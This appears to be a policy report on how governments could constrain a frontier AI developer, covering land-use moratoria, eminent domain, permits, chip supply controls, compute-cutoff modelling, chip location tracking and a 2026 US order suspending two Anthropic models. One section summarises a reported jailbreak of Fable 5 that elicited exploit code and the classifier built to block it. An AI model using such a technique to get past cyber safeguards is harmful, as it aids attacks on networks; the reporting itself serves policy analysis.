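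Rystad gives speculative projects little or no weight, so its estimate mostly leaves out projects that a pause might kill. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, quoted in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, estimated that about 13 GW of Texas capacity was immediately exposed to Hinojosa's win. He expected projects with power but no environmental permits to slip 12 to 18 months, and those with neither to go to Louisiana, Oklahoma "or nowhere". Rystad's method is probably the better guide for a frontier developer, since a site with a large committed tenant is not speculative. But a serious loss to one company may not be apparent from a national figure, because three gigawatts could be two or three very large sites, all leased to the same developer.

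Local governments have passed far more moratoria than states have, with even less effect. A moratorium is usually a temporary freeze on accepting new applications. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoria against individual project records and found that, together with New York's statewide pause, they were likely to delay three projects totalling 2.3 GW (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). SemiAnalysis did not count the TCEQ pause. Michigan has 45 local moratoria, but they affect almost no planned capacity. The city moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, did not apply to SpaceX's site at Brownsville because the city had removed the land from its limits. A Pennsylvania township's moratorium did work; the township adopted it before the developer NorthPoint had filed for the zoning exception it needed.

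On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers, which stops state environmental permits for up to a year. New York was an easy place to do this because it had only nine operating sites, totaling 205 MW, compared with 7,036 MW in Texas (Getlen, 2026, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*). More pauses may follow, since the incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia have also promised them. On 3 November, voters in 38 local jurisdictions considered at least 41 data center measures and approved nearly every moratorium among them (The National, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*).

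Courts do not always uphold these measures. In Missouri, companies tied to the developer Trent Overhue sued over two moratoria. They won an injunction against Benton County in October. In November, a judge denied them an injunction against the city of Springfield because they had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). Springfield expects to extend its moratorium through February.

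Opposition to a single project may have more effect than a general moratorium. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, according to *Data Center Power Demands Bring State Intervention in Texas* (Dotan, 2025). That total combines blocked and delayed projects, so it is hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's figure. Still, a council can target one company much more precisely by refusing to rezone a parcel than by imposing a moratorium.

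### Taking the land

A government can also force an owner to sell it a site, a power American law calls eminent domain. The Fifth Amendment requires that the taking be for public use and that the owner receive just compensation, which courts normally take to mean market value. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted a city's economic development plan as a public use. Texas voters amended the state constitution in 2009 to forbid takings that mainly serve to transfer land to a private party for economic development. Texas could therefore more easily take a data center for its own use than to pass it to a rival company.

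The timing depends on who is taking the land. A Texas authority must make an offer, wait at least 30 days before making its final one, and then give the owner at least 14 days to respond, so it cannot go to court for about six weeks. The judge then appoints three landowners to assess the price, and the authority may take possession once it deposits that sum, even if the owner appeals. The federal government can move faster because, under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, it gets title on the day it files its declaration and deposits its own estimate of the price. The judge decides when the occupants must leave, and the two sides can argue about the price for years afterwards.

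But federal officials can take land only if a statute authorises the purpose and Congress has provided the money. A gigawatt-scale site probably costs more than $10 billion, not counting the chips. Taking the land would also bring the building and its fixtures, but not necessarily the servers, which often belong to someone else. Officials would need separate authority to keep the servers.

A frontier developer that rents its site would have difficulty recovering its losses if the government took the property. Leases often end when that happens, and courts award compensation for land much more readily than for a disrupted business. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a family for the canning business they lost when the army took their land. The Court did allow compensation for lost customers in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), where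 the army had used a laundry temporarily.

### Building first: xAI's turbines

A permit requirement stops a builder only if the builder waits for the permit or someone enforces the requirement. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI, tested this with gas turbines at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee.

At the first site, Colossus 1, xAI began running turbines in 2024 under an exemption that let them operate for 364 days without a permit, as The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reported. Opponents counted as many as 35 turbines. The company eventually removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

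xAI then did the same on a larger scale, installing turbines between August and December 2025 at Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from its Colossus 2 data center. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality had told the company that it needed no air permit, because the turbines sat on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution, which allows private parties to bring such cases. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines with 495 MW of capacity. In May the NAACP asked the judge to stop the turbines while the case continued. By October there were 69 turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

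The federal government took xAI's side, though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said in January that such turbines were not exempt. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit threatened a power supply that military AI depended on. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported similar arguments from Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end a private suit on its own authority. She did not consider its national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

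On 30 October Judge Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the NAACP's suit, and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She has not ruled on whether xAI is liable, or on the request to stop the turbines. Setty (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, that the government had asked her for permission to appeal.

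More than a year after xAI installed the first turbines, nobody has made it switch any off. In March 2026 it received a permit for 41 turbines in a permanent 1.2 GW plant, and it says it will remove the temporary ones by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). The NAACP seeks penalties of up to about €107,000 a day for each violation. If the court counted one continuous violation, the penalty would be at most €39 million a year, which is small beside the $20 billion that xAI says it is investing at Southaven. Counting each of the 27 original turbines separately would raise the maximum to about €1 billion a year, a significant sum.

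The case is weaker evidence of what a hostile government could do, because a state regulator told xAI to go ahead and the Justice Department fought for it in court. If Mississippi had demanded a permit in July 2025, xAI would have had to wait or openly defy the state, which could have sued it at once.

### Sites already in use

Permits mostly give a government control over new sites. A new zoning rule or moratorium rarely closes a building that opened lawfully, because American zoning law generally lets an existing use continue. Stopping a running data center under land, building or environmental law requires a revoked permit or a court order, and sites that generate their own electricity are the most vulnerable to this.

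Large sources of air pollution need a federal operating permit, which lasts at most five years. The regulator can revoke it for cause, but normally gives notice and a chance to contest the decision, so the company would have weeks or months of warning. Losing the permit would shut down a site that runs entirely on gas turbines, while a site on the grid would lose its backup generators but keep running.

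Regulators have rarely wanted to go that far. In 2024 TCEQ cited SpaceX for discharging water without the right permit at its Texas launch site, settled for a $3,750 penalty and let the discharges continue for up to 300 days (The Texas Tribune, *Groups sue Texas agency over SpaceX water discharges*, 2024). The agency had 1,480 enforcement cases waiting in August 2025 (High Plains Public Radio, *Texas environmental agency struggles with backlogs after years of budget cuts*, 2025). A backlog that large protects most violators, but it also lets officials choose which case to pursue first.

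The government can act fastest under section 303 of the Clean Air Act. If pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger to the public and going to court first would take too long, the head of the EPA can order a polluter to stop immediately, for up to 60 days. An order against gas turbines like xAI's would cut off hundreds of megawatts the same day, and the company could not easily get replacements, since the wait for some large turbines now exceeds five years. But the EPA would have to show that the exhaust was dangerous, even if its real objection to the company was something else.

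## The supply of new chips

A data center with power and permits still needs chips, and most of the best ones come from Taiwan. In Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), President Trump cited a Commerce Department finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. An American frontier developer therefore depends on a long foreign supply chain, which the US government can interrupt at several points. If the government cut off a company's supply, the damage would depend on how quickly its rivals added chips.

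### From the factory to the data center

A typical AI chip begins as a silicon wafer at a TSMC factory in Taiwan, where processing takes about three months. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages the processor, joining it to stacks of fast memory, most of it from South Korea. Manufacturers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States build the packaged chips into servers. The importer takes the servers through customs, and technicians at the data center need some weeks to install and test them.

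The United States can control exports of chips made in Taiwan through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods that rely on US technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). TSMC's factories use American equipment and software, so the rule covers their output. Since 19 November 2026, chip factories and packaging firms worldwide have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Designers apply to a committee of US officials for approved status, under an April rule from the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

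The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through intermediaries. If Commerce applied it to an American designer, it could stop that designer's chips before they left Taiwan, and only a few officials and TSMC would have to act. But AI companies mostly use chips designed by Nvidia, Google or Amazon, and blocking any of those designers would cut off thousands of other customers. Commerce could instead name the AI company as a forbidden end user, as it did with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Export law is poorly suited to that, because these chips are being shipped into the United States.

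The government can tax chips at the border. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, and Trump used it on 14 January 2026 to impose a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff affected very little, partly because its technical limits, listed in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, are narrow. The chips it covers include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*), neither of which is the newest of its kind. Chips for American data centers are also exempt. In the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country with little or no tariff paid, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

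The exemption gives officials some control over individual importers. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI, and the proclamation lets the commerce secretary require certificates showing how the importer will use the chips. A company whose certificates officials rejected would owe $250 million on each $1 billion of chips that the tariff covers.

The administration may also narrow the exemption. The commerce secretary's review of the data center market was due on 1 July, and the department had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that he wanted a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to American manufacturing, Law360 reported in *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Separate tariffs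 that the administration proposed in November exclude chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

Even a broad tariff would do much less harm than a ban. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology industry lobby group CCIA, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centers. CCIA has an incentive to make the cost look high, but if its figure is right, the same budget would buy about 13% less capacity. The industry's purchases grow about 2.5 times a year, so this would put a developer roughly two months behind schedule.

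Customs officers can also hold a shipment. US law gives them five working days to decide whether to release or detain goods they examine. If they have not ruled within 30 days, the law treats the goods as excluded, and the importer can protest and then sue in the Court of International Trade. Officers could therefore delay a shipment of servers for a month or more over a plausible question about its origin, then do the same to the next one. In 2022 they held more than a thousand shipments of solar equipment on suspicion of forced labour.

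Under the Defense Production Act, an American supplier must fill orders that carry the act's priority rating before its unrated ones. The government could therefore delay an AI company's chips, without naming the company, by placing a large rated order with Nvidia. Rated orders unintentionally caused a similar delay in late 2020, when Horizon Therapeutics ran short of an eye drug for months because the contractor that filled its vials had to make Covid vaccines first.

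The government could make a reasonable case that it needs the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. But a rated order displaces only as many chips as it buys, so to cut off a frontier developer's supply this way, the government would have to buy chips on the same scale as the developer. The act also lets the government allocate materials directly, but it has rarely used this power since the Cold War.

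### Pressure on a few sellers

An informal request might work as well as any of these laws, because there are so few sellers. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Nvidia has strong reasons to keep the White House happy, and might well move one customer to the back of the queue if the president asked. In August 2025 it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from certain sales in China. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and came back after 11 days, and Trump helped arrange his return, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

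Nvidia has political influence, however. In 2025, with White House support, it persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on chips before they went to China. A request to Nvidia alone would also leave Google's chips available. Broadcom, which helps Google make them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Together they had the computing power of about 2 million of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that serves as a common unit. That was twice the previous quarter's figure. Google and Amazon would also lose money by obeying, because they have invested in Anthropic.

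### Stock and flow

In most industries a company could run for years on the equipment it already has, but shipments of AI chips grow so fast that most installed compute is always recent. The last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if chips never wore out, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If installed compute grows 2.5 times a year, chips more than two years old make up only 16% of it.

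A small model gives the cost of a cutoff. Suppose a company and its rival have equal compute on the day deliveries to the company stop. A fraction *f* of the company's chips fails each year, and the rival's compute multiplies by *g* each year. After *T* years the company's compute, as a share of the rival's, is

(1 − *f*)^*T* ÷ *g*^*T*.

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, and 2.7-fold a year for company-owned ones. Later figures are mostly higher. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI also reports that the new capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The table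 assumes that no chips fail.

| Rival's yearly growth | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 63% | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| 3 times | 58% | 33% | 19% | 11% |
| 4 times (OpenAI's recent pace) | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

At any of these rates, a company that started level with its rival and then stopped receiving new chips would have half the rival's compute or less within about nine months. Under a ban on new orders, that period would start late because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It would start almost immediately under a customs hold, though the company could still add any servers already in the country but not yet running.

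The model assumes that the rival keeps growing. If the government stopped all imports of AI chips, American developers would all stop growing at home, and only foreign companies, or American ones with sites abroad, would gain. The government would have to single out one company to set it back relative to its domestic rivals.

A company that the government singled out could rent chips that others already own. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top developers' control. Outbidding the current users would be expensive, but a company with Anthropic's cash could do it for a while. The government would have to stop this through the cloud providers, so a cutoff that covers only new chips is weaker than it appears in the table.

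### How long chips last

The best public record of failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the chips or the links between them caused 30% of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused 17%. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 200 chips, a rate of about 8% a year. The real rate of permanent loss is probably well below that, because a restart clears many faults and technicians can repair others.

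*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a separate estimate of about one failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is about 17% per chip per year for failures of every kind, the same as the rate for all of Meta's interruptions. Newer chips may be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the H100 runs for less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100.

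Chip failures hardly change the model's result. With *f* at 8% and *g* at 2.5, the company's share is 37% instead of 40% after 12 months, and 22% instead of 25% after 18 months. Rivals' growth matters far more. Failures do more harm to individual training runs, because thousands of chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. A company without replacements would have to keep some healthy chips idle as spares.

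Chips usually become uneconomic before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. A company that could not buy new chips would run its old ones for longer. Even if 8% of the remaining chips failed each year, about two thirds would still work after five years.

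### Better software on the same chips

A company with a frozen stock of chips can keep improving its models, because researchers keep finding ways to train them with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range was five to 14 months (5.3 to 1.8 times a year). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about four times a year. OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for image recognition halved more slowly between 2012 and 2019, every 16 months, or 1.7 times a year.

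The central estimate is that software gains let a chip do 2.8 times as much work after a year. If 8% of the company's chips failed during a year without deliveries, the remaining chips would still do 2.6 times the work that the full stock did at the start. The company's models would keep improving, and customers might notice nothing. But a rival that made the same software gains and also increased its chip stock to 2.5 times its original size would have seven times its starting capacity. The company would therefore fall behind long before its own progress stopped.

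These estimates may overstate how much software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements behind the 2012–2023 gains in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the total. It attributed most of the rest to a change in model design whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. A company that couldn't increase its compute would gain less from such changes. It would also have fewer chips than its rivals for testing new ideas, so its software would probably improve more slowly than theirs, though it could copy whatever they published.

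To keep its position against a rival whose compute grows 2.5 times a year, the company would have to improve its software about 2.7 times as fast as the rival does. If the rival's software improves 2.8 times a year, the company's would have to improve nearly eight times. Nobody has measured software improving that fast over a whole year, and only a software intelligence explosion would plausibly produce that pace.

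### China's limits on its own developers

China's government has restricted its own developers' chip purchases since 2025. The United States had limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and sales effectively stopped around August. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state money.

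Trump then agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, a total of some $54 billion. In January 2026, the same week Washington cleared the exports, Chinese customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter the country. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. One source called the instructions "basically a ban for now". The authorities gave no reason and did not make clear whether the restrictions were permanent.

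By 11 May, US officials had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Few reached the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s that month without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

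Beijing restricted purchases of American chips with very few people and no new statute. Because it published no order, the companies had no text to challenge, and officials could relax the policy one company at a time. In July they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that each could buy limited quantities for training models, while Beijing wanted them to prioritise Chinese processors for running them. A government that decides how many chips each developer gets can favour or punish any of them, although Beijing's motive seems to have been independence from American technology.

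Some chips still got past the restrictions. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. The high price is evidence that far too few were getting in to meet demand.

Chinese firms could also use chips in foreign data centers over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that provides companies with Chinese headquarters or parents with more remote compute than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. The rule therefore made Beijing's own limits harder to evade. An American developer cut off by its own government would have more alternatives than Chinese firms have, unless other countries also cut it off.

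### Chips that report where they are

A developer cut off from chip deliveries at home might buy chips abroad, so a government that wants its cutoff to last needs to know where chips go. The simplest technical method for locating a chip is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but could not make it look nearer without stealing the key. Slow networks make the estimate less precise, but it is often good enough to tell one region from another.

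The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require safeguards of this general kind on advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill leaves the method to the Commerce Department, which could choose occasional inspections instead of electronic tracking and would have up to a year to act. Rehman objects that an owner could move chips before an inspection that is not random. The committee's version does not compel companies to build in location tracking or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

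The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them, though he had nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. This largely settles the argument about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand an owner who tried to defeat it.

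On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to add it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two companion measures went in with it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None of the three was law in early December.

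All three are aimed at China, but the Chip Security Act would also affect an American developer's options. The act covers chips abroad, so Washington could learn which overseas sites held them and press the owners not to rent them to a company it had cut off. The government would have a much stronger power if a future law also made chips stop working without a fresh permit, because it could then act on chips already installed as well as on new deliveries.

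## Orders to switch off a model, and cuts to network access

A government can also stop people from using a company's models without interfering with its buildings, power or chips. The United States did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026. The technology research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

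### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported that he already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it.

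At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the Export Administration Regulations, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

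This was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, can write to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the June decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), on what basis the department could skip the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for controls on emerging technology.

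### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

US export law also applies inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer in a California office is therefore an export to India, unless she is a lawful permanent resident. Lutnick's letter combined this rule with an ordinary export ban, so it covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

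Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An account normally comes with an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, from people Anthropic never deals with. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that a foreign contractor's use of an internal tool built on Fable 5 could count as a deemed export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

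The shutdown was therefore wider than the letter required. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it may also have served a political purpose, since a worldwide outage attracts more attention than a partial one. But the 90-minute deadline is enough to explain why the shutdown was so wide. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked its business customers to certify who their users were.

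### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way past the model's safeguards, that was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon.

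In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic then spent two weeks testing other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

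These are a company's tests of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. The outcome of the dispute also fits Anthropic's account better. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

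It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had refused an earlier request to act, because the people describing that conversation were involved in the dispute. Another report said the order was partly due to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

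### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed off. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

A company can check a list of organisations much more easily than the citizenship of every user, so Anthropic could follow this version of the order as written. But the order also let the government choose the customers. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI similarly limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request and without any order.

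Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic also promised government evaluators access to its most capable models before release, and some of its compute for testing and research. The government thus gained influence over future models by lifting an order that had taken it very little effort to impose.

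Commerce can bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for barring Canadians and Britons. Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

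Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt probably does not export anything. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

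Earlier BIS opinions and a House bill also weaken the government's case. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

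The other side has two serious arguments. First, access might give away much of the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing it. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on a whole model, and Lutnick's letter named the models. The case for controlling the weights is much stronger, because they are the technology. But customers never receive them, so an order limited to weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers.

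BIS has since gone further with chips, in its November rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the statute allows all of the new rule. However, the rule attaches the licence to a physical chip, which is clearly an exported item, and does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is also an exported item.

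Anthropic never brought the question to court, but one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority and that a model is "informational material", which another trade statute protects from presidential controls. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Even an order based on a weak legal theory can keep a model offline until a court examines it, which in most courts would take longer than the 18 days this order lasted.

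### Anthropic switched the models off itself

The June order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed it. The company publicly disagreed with the decision, but its own engineers disabled the models, and no official entered a data center or touched a server. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If Anthropic had taken that view and refused, the models would have kept answering questions while prosecutors prepared a case. The government would have had to threaten Anthropic's executives or go to other companies.

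On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, saying that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself blocked visitors with Italian IP addresses from ChatGPT; the authority did not ask internet providers to do so. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check.

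Many Italians got around the restriction. Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 software developers and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time.

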